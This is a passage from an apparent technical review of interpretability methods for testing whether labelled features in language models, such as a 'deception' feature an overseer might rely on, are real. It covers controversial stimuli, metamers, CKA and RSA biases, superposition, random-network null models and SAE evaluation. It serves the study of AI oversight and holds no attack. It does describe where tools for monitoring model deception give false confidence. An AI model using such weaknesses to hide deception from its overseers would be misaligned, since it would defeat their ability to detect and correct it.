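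*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to text. The study asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across, and compared their choices with the probabilities from nine language models. On random pairs from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. On pairs chosen because two models disagreed, the models differed clearly, and six of the nine fell below the noise ceiling. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA gave a higher probability to the sentence about rust, which all ten people who saw the pair also chose.

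The researchers then replaced words one at a time to create sentences on which two models disagreed more. Every model except GPT-2 now fell below the ceiling, and the weakest did worse than guessing. For all nine models, including GPT-2, when the model rated an altered sentence as at least as likely as the natural one it came from, people usually still preferred the natural one.

The same method can compare two rival labels for a feature instead of two models. If a feature might mean "deception" or "menace", useful texts would be a blunt but truthful warning of eviction and a cheerful lie about a refund. People first confirm which label applies to each text. If the feature is active on only one text, that is evidence against the label that doesn't apply to it, while activity on both texts or neither is evidence against both labels. The method also works for two features with the same label.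 A developer could search for texts on which only one of the features is active and ask people whether the label applies.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) seems to come closest to this. In its system, GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. One feature in the open model Qwen3-4B had a published label about negative contractions ending in "n't". Test texts with "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it at all, and the system narrowed the label to "can't". A feature in Gemma-2-2B for locks in program code stayed inactive on a sentence about a man locking a door.

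Han and colleagues tested ten features from each of four layers in three models, comparing their labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. The average score for whether new texts written from a label activate the feature rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with theirs. The average score for predicting activations in existing text rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. Neuronpedia's labels thus described text similar to the text they were based on fairly well, but were a poor guide to what else would activate the feature.

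This falls short of a controversial-stimuli test in two ways. The system mostly writes each text to fit one explanation, but the text may also fit rival explanations. For example, a threatening scam would activate both a feature for deception and a feature for menace. There were also no human judges, so both the meaning of the labels and the choice of matching texts depended on GPT-5. This is a serious problem for a label like "deception", though a minor one for "can't".

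### Different stimuli that a model treats alike

The third design uses images that differ physically but produce almost the same activations at a chosen stage of a model. They are called metamers, after the term for physically different lights that look the same colour to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created them for artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one stage of processing, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced almost the same activations at that stage. All later stages also matched, so the network gave both images the same category. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise the new image too.

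People mostly couldn't recognise the images. Groups of about 20 people sorted them into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, recognition fell as the matched stage got later, and it was close to chance at the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results with sounds. Four of the first five vision networks had ranked between 1st and 11th on a benchmark for predicting neural responses, so a network could score well on that benchmark and still have this problem.

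Feather and colleagues ruled out some likely causes. Networks trained without category labels failed in the same way, and so did networks trained to rely less on texture. Training on images altered to fool the network made its metamers easier to recognise, but still harder than natural images. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that affect both people and other networks.

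A metamer test of a feature labelled "deception" would use texts that activate the feature as strongly as a known lie does but otherwise differ from that lie as much as possible. If people see no deception in these texts, the feature responds to something other than deception. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a labelled feature.

The method would need some changes to work on text. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can, but they can be replaced one at a time, as in the language study. Matching one feature is also much easier than matching a whole stage, because it fixes one number instead of thousands, so a search would probably find gibberish that activates the feature. Gibberish is weak evidence of how the feature behaves on ordinary text. The developer should therefore accept only fluent texts, and mix them with real lies and honest statements so that the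 judges don't know which is which.

Metamers can reveal false alarms but not misses. To find lies on which the feature stays inactive, the developer has to start with many different texts that people agree are deceptive and check the feature on each.

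## Dimensionality, variance and superposition

Even with well-chosen texts, the similarity score between two systems depends on how many units each system has, how much of the variation in its activations each feature accounts for, and how its features share units. The score can therefore be close to 1 for systems with nothing in common and close to 0 for systems with exactly the same features.

### High scores from random numbers

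Two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with 1,000 rows for stimuli and 1,000 columns for units, have a linear CKA of about 0.5. With 8,000 columns in each, it is about 0.89. For random tables like these, the average CKA is close to the number of units divided by the total number of units and stimuli. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this the width confounder because it makes wider models look more alike.

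CKA can be high between two unrelated sets of random activations. With many units, random activations for different stimuli are almost at right angles to each other, so their inner products are small compared with each stimulus's inner product with itself. Both sets therefore produce tables of inner products with large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. This shared pattern raises CKA, much as leaving in the zeros on the diagonal raises RSA scores.

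High dimensionality inflates CKA most when a test includes few concepts. To test the relation claim, a researcher might compare the directions for 40 emotions in two models with 2,304 units each. CKA would be about 0.98 even if all the directions were random.

Real activations are less spread out than random numbers, so their chance level is lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all random pairings of one system's stimuli with the other's:

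chance CKA = √(P × P′) / (M − 1)

M is the number of stimuli, and P and P′ are the two systems' effective numbers of dimensions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along a system's principal directions, then P = (Σλ)² / Σλ². For example, a layer of 2,000 units whose variance is spread evenly over 50 directions has a P of 50. With 1,000 stimuli, the chance level for two such layers is therefore 0.05.

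A debiased version of CKA removes the chance level. It uses the tables of inner products K and L before centring, with their diagonals set to zero. Writing kᵢ and lᵢ for the sums of their rows, we first compute

H(K, L) = [ Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ) / ((M − 1)(M − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (M − 2) ] / (M(M − 3))

and then

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

The first term of H compares the off-diagonal entries of the two tables, and the other two terms replace centring. Identical systems still score 1, but the average over random pairings is now exactly 0. Scores for random pairings have a standard deviation of √(2/(M(M − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,000 stimuli and 0.037 for 40.

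Regression has a similar problem. With 100 stimuli, 50 units of pure noise will on average explain about half the variance in any set of responses, and 99 units will explain all of it. Testing on held-out stimuli exposes this, but Gröger and colleagues warn that regressions with many dimensions can still inflate scores and fail to identify the models that are like the brain. A network with more dimensions gives the regression more features to combine, so it may predict a brain region better even if its features are no more similar to that region's. This may be why larger language models no longer matched the brain reliably better than smaller ones once researchers controlled for the number of features.

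### Are AI models converging?

The width confounder is central to a dispute about whether AI models are becoming alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. If so, we would have some reason to expect a capable model's features to resemble human concepts, since people learn about the same reality.

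Much of the evidence came from a measure called neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia pictures through vision models and the pictures' captions through language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged together. The overlap was higher for more capable language models.

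Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They corrected for the models' depth as well as their width. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, but the highest of many chance scores tends to be larger when there are more layers. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions, recomputed the highest score, and repeated this many times to find a threshold t that chance scores exceed only 5 per cent of the time. They then converted each real score s to

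calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t)

or to zero if s was below t. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. The chance level of neighbour overlap is 10 in 1,023 however wide the models are. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they named this weaker hypothesis after Aristotle.

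Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the shared neighbours show much. Among only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a captioned photo of a car, the vision model may then pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same type of car. The overlap was stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that the models agree on broad categories but not on details. The rise in overlap with model capability also levelled off for recent language models.

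The next reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), disputed the Aristotelian view from the other side. It argued that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once: neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. It compared the models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. After calibration, the share of links that two models had in common also tended to rise with capability. The trend flattened when shared links counted for less if their lengths differed between the models. The paper concluded that models converge on which items are related, even globally, but much less on distances.

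Shi and colleagues then challenged both the trees and the calibration. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by vision and language models. Comparing trees therefore mostly repeats the measurement of neighbour overlap.

Shi and colleagues object that the calibration's threshold may come from the wrong layers. Suppose the best-matching pair of layers scores 0.70 and has a chance level of 0.30, while another pair scores 0.66 and has a chance level of 0.65. The highest shuffled score will then be about 0.65, so the calibrated score is 0.05/0.35 = 0.14, although the best pair is far above its own chance level. In all four families of language models they tested, the threshold followed the highest chance level. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1,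 but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. With debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero in every layer, calibration changed the correlation by at most 0.06 in any family. When they fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in ordinary CKA.

This doesn't establish the Platonic hypothesis. The test included only three sizes of LLaMA-1, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers separately also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. In another model family, normalising the activations differently reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues say only that global convergence "remains open", which seems right.

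Agreement on broad categories is the best supported of these findings. If it extended to people, it would support a coarse version of the relation claim, in which guilt is closer to shame than to arithmetic, but not finer claims, such as that guilt is closer to shame than to regret.

### Features that dominate the score

Even without a chance level, a score gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what matters most to the model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, with the same kind of final step from the last hidden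 layer to each answer. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property accounted for over half the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

To see how this affects RSA, suppose a difference in the easy property adds 10 to the squared distance between two stimuli, and a difference in the hard property adds 1. If the properties are independent and there are many stimuli, this network's distances have a correlation above 0.99 with those of a network that represents only the easy property, and a correlation of 0.10 with those of a network that represents only the hard property.

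The trained networks showed the same pattern. Networks that computed both the easy and the hard property looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard properties looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones.

The gap arose partly because networks usually learn easy properties first. Training them on the hard property first narrowed it. Hard properties can also have several equally good solutions. To check whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can compute "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The intermediate steps differ, so the variance is spread over patterns that don't correspond to the final property. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first and also counted the variance from every pattern in its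 inputs, the gap disappeared. Properties present in 10 per cent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

These biases don't always favour the easy property. ResNets, a type of vision network, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. Small networks slightly favoured the hard property when trained with a common method and moderate dropout, which switches off units at random during training.

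Variance doesn't measure how much a network uses a property either. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the small network's answer about one property for every input, without affecting its other answer, by steering it along the direction for that property. The hard property had low variance and needed a smaller shift, because its two values were closer together.

For an overseer, deception is probably more like the hard property, and a text's language and topic are more like the easy one. Two models could therefore have nearly identical geometries because both represent language and topic, even if only one represents deception. Noise ceilings have the same weakness. If people represent a hard property in different ways, the similarities between their brain responses will mostly reflect easy properties, and a model could reach the ceiling without representing the hard one.

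Choosing another measure doesn't solve this. RSA with cosine distances gave similar results, and soft matching relies on correlations between units, which also depend mostly on the features with the most variance. Canonical correlation gives every direction equal weight, but only two directions in the last hidden layer of the small network could affect its answers, so most of the extra weight would go to noise.

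SAEs are also biased toward high-variance features, because reconstructing a feature with little variance barely reduces their error. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may therefore miss features that matter to the model's computation.

### The same features in different superpositions

Superposition can make systems with identical features look different. A network with two units can represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Another can represent the same features with the first two arrows pointing in opposite directions and the third at right angles to both. If the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally, linear CKA between the networks is 0.84.

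Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out how large this effect can be. Let z be the list of strengths of n features for one stimulus, and let the activation of m units be

y = Az

where each column of the table A is the direction of one feature, and m is smaller than n. The inner product of the activations for stimuli i and j is then

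yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ G zⱼ, with G = AᵀA

G is the matrix of inner products between the features' directions. If every feature had its own unit, the off-diagonal entries would all be zero, but under superposition some of them must be nonzero.

Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, have a mean of zero and vary equally. With many stimuli, the feature strengths then average out of the formula for CKA. If G′ is the second network's table, what remains is

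CKA ≈ Σ GᵢⱼG′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Gᵢⱼ² × Σ G′ᵢⱼ²)

In the example with three features, this is 4/√(4.5 × 5) = 0.84. RSA gives the same result if it compares inner products instead of distances. The score depends on how each network arranges its features, even though both have the same ones.

To get a typical value, suppose each network arranges its features at random, so that all the entries of A and A′ are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1.

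- The numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of A′Aᵀ, which has m rows and m columns. Each entry is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, so its square averages n. The total is m²n.
- For the denominator, we need the sum of the squared entries of AAᵀ. Its m diagonal entries are sums of n squares, and their own squares average n² + 2n. The squares of the other m(m − 1) entries average n. The total is mn(m + n + 1), and it is the same for A′.

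Dividing the first total by the second gives

expected score ≈ m / (m + n + 1)

Two networks that each hold the same 10,000 features in 1,000 units therefore score about 0.09. Regression does no better, because one network's activations predict only about 10 per cent (m/n) of the variance in the other's.

If at most k of the n features are active at once, a constant multiple of k ln(n/k) units is enough to recover them exactly. With 20 of 10,000 features active, k ln(n/k) is about 124, so 1,000 units would probably be plenty. In simulations with 1,000 features, the scores closely followed the formula.

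Superposition can also make a pair of networks that share more features score lower than a pair that share fewer, which Liu and colleagues call rank inversion. Suppose each network has 1,000 features. In the first pair, both networks have the same features, but one represents them in 300 units and the other in 100. In the second pair, the networks share only 700 features, but both have 300 units. The same kind of calculation gives the first pair an expected score of 0.14 and the second pair 0.16. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where the networks shared between 70 and 100 per cent of their features.

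Random arrangements are a pessimistic assumption, because networks that learn from similar data may arrange their features in similar ways. The evidence for preferred axes suggests that they do to some extent. Real features also occur together, unlike those in the derivation. The figure of 0.09 therefore shows how far a score can fall, but it shouldn't be used to correct the scores of real models.

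The derivation also offers another explanation for why similarity rises with model size. Larger models have more units, so they may need to compress their features less, which would raise their scores even if they shared no more features than smaller models do. Debiasing CKA wouldn't remove this effect, because it would persist with any number of stimuli.

### Comparing SAE features instead

If superposition hides shared features, researchers can extract the features first and compare those. Liu and colleagues tried this in simulations where they knew the true features. SAEs trained only on the activations recovered much of the agreement that superposition had hidden, provided there were enough units to make recovery possible.

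Liu and colleagues then compared 630 pairs of layers in DINO and CLIP, two families of vision models, using 50,000 photographs. For most pairs, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the two SAEs in each pair together and rewarded each SAE for learning features that could reconstruct the other model's activations, which may by itself have improved these predictions.

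Longon and colleagues avoided this by training each SAE separately. They first built pairs of toy networks that compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Comparing SAE features instead of units greatly raised the soft matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 units. It lowered the score for those with 8, possibly because the two networks in a pair had kept different features.

Longon and colleagues next compared image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The soft matching score rose in the deeper layers but fell in a middle layer of ResNet50. In the one person whose results they report in detail, SAE features also predicted brain responses to photographs better than raw units did, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for a vision transformer. The SAEs were trained without brain data, so the improvement can't come from fitting them to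 the brain responses. As a control, they used SAEs with random weights to test whether extra dimensions and sparsity are enough to raise a score.

The results were worse when Longon and colleagues used SAE features on both sides of a regression, with scores mostly lower than those for the raw units, even though both networks' features should have been free of superposition. They suggest that the two SAEs' reconstruction errors add up. They also accept that an SAE may raise a score by constructing new representations instead of recovering the ones the network uses.

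The remedy therefore assumes that the SAE has found the right features, but whether it has is part of what an overseer wants to know. Liu and colleagues note that SAEs trained on identical data can divide it into different features. Suppose two models represent deception in the same way, but one model's SAE has a single feature for it while the other's has separate features for lies and misleading omissions. A one-to-one comparison would then understate the models' agreement. A comparison could also overstate agreement, since two SAEs might produce similar features only because they share a design and a set of texts. Ruling this out requires a comparison with untrained networks, as with raw activations.

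## Whether a feature comes from the model, the text or the tool

Brain imaging has a famous example of a false positive. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found voxels in the salmon that significantly predicted the emotional situations.

The mistake was to run many tests without correcting for their number. If a scan contains 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and the analysis accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, about 500 voxels will pass. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5 per cent.

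*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and that this correction solves only the easiest of them. In its opening demonstration, a copy of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes correlations like these, but a probe on a random network can also beat chance by using real information from the text. The word "dreadful" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. Random layers scramble the list without destroying it, so a classifier can still learn that reviews with this word are negative.

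### Comparing a model with random copies of itself

The remedy is a null model, a system known to lack the structure in question, which researchers put through the same analysis. For the origin claim, this is usually the same architecture with random weights. If b out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the probability of such a result without any learning is estimated as

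p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks.

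The remaining task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end.

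A null model that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the other layers shows what those layers add, not what the whole model learned, because the embeddings are also a product of training. Other null models randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy, and each tests something different. A layer can fail such a test and still contain the information. Most layers of BERT, for example, contain information about parts of speech, but no more than the words themselves supply.

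The paper also distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability. Estimation error is variation from limited data or the choice of random seed and settings, and more data or more runs reduce it. An explanation is non-identifiable when incompatible alternatives fit the evidence equally well, in which case more evidence of the same kind doesn't help.

Suppose a network copies its input into two units, A and B, and its output is on if either unit is on. An explanation based only on A predicts the output correctly for every input, and so does one based only on B, so testing more inputs cannot distinguish them. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which rules out the B-only explanation. Forcing B on rules out the A-only explanation in the same way.

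Two SAEs can disagree because neither was trained on enough data, or because two different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well. SAEs may have both problems. A comparison with random networks detects features that require no learning by the model, but it detects neither of these problems.

### Features from networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

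- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers instead of each token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice

They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each version. They drew 100 random features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored how well the labels predicted which tokens activated the features.

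In Pythia-6.9B, the random networks produced good label scores when given real text, and these overlapped with the scores for the trained model. The control, which had all the trained weights but received meaningless input, scored close to chance. The result depends on model size. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear gap.

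Heap and colleagues expected the features themselves to differ, and checked this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. They took a feature's strongest examples and calculated pₜ, the share of its total activation that fell on token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds equally to 16 tokens has an entropy of 4. The results for the larger models were roughly as follows:

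| Version | Label score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises from layer to layer |
| Random weights | High | Low, with no such rise |
| Random input (control) | Near chance | High throughout |

The features of random networks mostly detected one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label correctly. If a feature is active only on the word "guilt", the label "guilt" will predict its activity very well, even in a network that cannot complete a sentence. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept either, since the control's features also had high entropy. But a feature with both an accurate label and high entropy is harder to explain without learning, at least in these experiments.

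Why should a random network contain sparse features at all? Part of the answer is simple algebra. Suppose that the input is already a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The multiplication changes the directions but not the strengths, so an SAE may find the same features before and after it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with such steps and found that the outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were plain noise. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the architecture rather than the text, but they leave open how much.

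### Tests on which training makes a difference

Label scores are a weak test of where a feature comes from, but other tests better separate trained networks from random ones. For *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,000 features on one layer of Pythia-1B, before and after the model's own training.

One test uses texts that people have already labelled for a concept, such as the writer's profession or the text's language. It picks the few SAE features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on them. Another test starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which has learned to predict profession from gender. Researchers then switch off the SAE features most closely connected with gender. If the SAE has separated gender from profession,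 the classifier should become better at telling professors from nurses in a balanced set.

On both tests, SAEs from the trained model did significantly better than those from the untrained model, which did about as well as reading the residual stream directly, or worse. But the trained model's label scores were only slightly higher, which fits the result of Heap and colleagues despite a different scoring method.

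The random network did better on one test, which switches off the features for one category and measures whether classifiers for the other categories keep working. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because classifiers on the untrained model were already less accurate. The same warning applies to some of the results in favour of training. Classifiers with access to the whole residual stream were right 94 per cent of the time in the trained model and 84 per cent in the untrained one, so an SAE on the untrained model had less to find. This hardly matters for the origin claim, since the extra information in the trained model came from training. But 84 per cent is a high score for an untrained network, and anyone who sees only the trained model's score could wrongly attribute most of it to training.

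All these scores either average over many features or depend on whichever features fit a concept best, but an overseer wants to know about one feature. A developer could adapt the test by training an SAE on each of 20 random networks and finding the feature in each that best separates deceptive from honest texts. If the "deception" feature from the real model separates new texts better than all 20, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The developer has to compare it with the best feature from each random network because they also chose the real one from thousands. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 processor to train each of their SAEs, so training 20 would take about ten days on one processor.

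### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can use a random network to test whether training the model matters. Korznikov and colleagues instead tested the effect of training the SAE, starting with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 active features from a list of 3,200, each a random direction. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct average number active at a time.

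They tried four types. TopK keeps a fixed number of active features for each input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka learns a hierarchy of features. In one setting, all features were equally common. In the other, which is closer to real data, their frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to about one in 300,000. These are the shares of the true features that the SAEs recovered:

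| Type of SAE | Equally common features | Features of very different frequency |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three less successful types of SAE still reconstructed the activations moderately well, explaining about 67 per cent of the variance in the first setting and 71 per cent in the second. In the first setting, BatchTopK reached this level while closely matching only 3 of the 3,200 features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

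The test is hard because 100 units leave little room for recovery when 20 of 3,200 features are active (k ln(n/k) is about 101). TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so recovery was possible, but that success may not carry over to language models, where TopK did no better than the other types in the tests below. When frequencies varied, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. This result is more worrying for an overseer because deception is probably rare in most of the text used to train SAEs.

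For real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In another, the encoder was random, so chance determined which inputs activated each feature most strongly, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

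In the headline figures, SAEs with random parts scored 0.87 on interpretability (how well labels predict a feature's activity), against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing for a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The editing test replaces some of the features active on "Paris" with those active on "Tokyo". An SAE scores well if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

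These figures come from different versions. No single SAE with random parts matched the trained one on everything, as the detailed results for BatchTopK show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The random encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was no difference. "Match" seems too strong for these results, though the gaps are smaller than most people would have expected.

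The soft-frozen SAE, which did best overall, is less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the SAE may learn 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with f. The variance explained fell to 0.69, but probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

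Their best explanation for the probing scores is the large number of candidates tested, as with the salmon. Among 73,728 features, even random ones, a few will happen to follow any given concept fairly well, and the test picks the best. Testing on new texts doesn't remove the problem, because a random direction that carries some information about a concept will also carry it in new texts.

These results show that an SAE can get good scores without having found the components the model uses. They don't show that the features of ordinary SAEs are meaningless. All the SAEs with random parts worked on activations from a trained model, and a random direction in those activations can reflect something the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say it is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence for an SAE would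 be stronger if it clearly outscored versions of itself with random parts.

### Features that recur

If a feature exists only because of an SAE's random starting weights, an SAE with different starting weights probably won't contain it. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn different features. Other researchers had found that a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Both findings suggest that the features depend heavily on the tool.

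Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model could have a fixed set of true features in spite of this. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of these "atomic" features, as in the superposition hypothesis, and ask which of them an SAE with only m features would find. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, with the features numbered from the most to the least common. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features after the m-th. Their recovery principle is that the SAE finds feature i whenever

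pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. A larger SAE leaves fewer features in the tail, so T(m) falls and rarer features pass the test. The common features found by a small SAE should therefore also appear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Disagreement should be greatest among rare features, which an SAE may miss or merge.

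The theorem requires that no feature appear almost only alongside another, that the SAE allow the right number of active features, and that its error be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. SAEs don't always meet the last condition. In the synthetic test with equally common features, the true features would have explained nearly all the variance, but three of the four types of SAE explained only two thirds of it.

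The guarantee is also modest. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of features the theorem guarantees grows only as the square root of m. An SAE 32 times larger would be guaranteed to find about 5.7 times as many.

The experimental results were much better than that. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They matched features one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. When they compared which texts activated the features, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. As the theory predicts, more common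 features were more likely to persist in the larger SAEs.

SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, shared at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that similar data cannot by itself explain the overlap. But principal components are a weak comparison, because they must be at right angles to one another and depend on the overall mix of texts. SAEs fitted to the activations of an untrained embedding model would be a better comparison.

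The theory also explains why some features disappear and come back as SAEs get larger. Suppose a model has separate features for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with room for only one feature learns something like "pet". With room for two, it does best to learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three of the model's features. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words beginning with "a". One feature covered most of them in small SAEs, none did in medium-sized ones, and one did again in the largest. The pattern disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active features at a time. If an overseer's SAE has features for fraud and cheating but none for deception in general, the model may therefore still have the general concept.

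The theory similarly explains features with several meanings as mixtures that a small SAE has too few features to separate. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features, one feature was active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The SAE with 131,072 features had separate features for these subjects.

### Why recurrence is not enough

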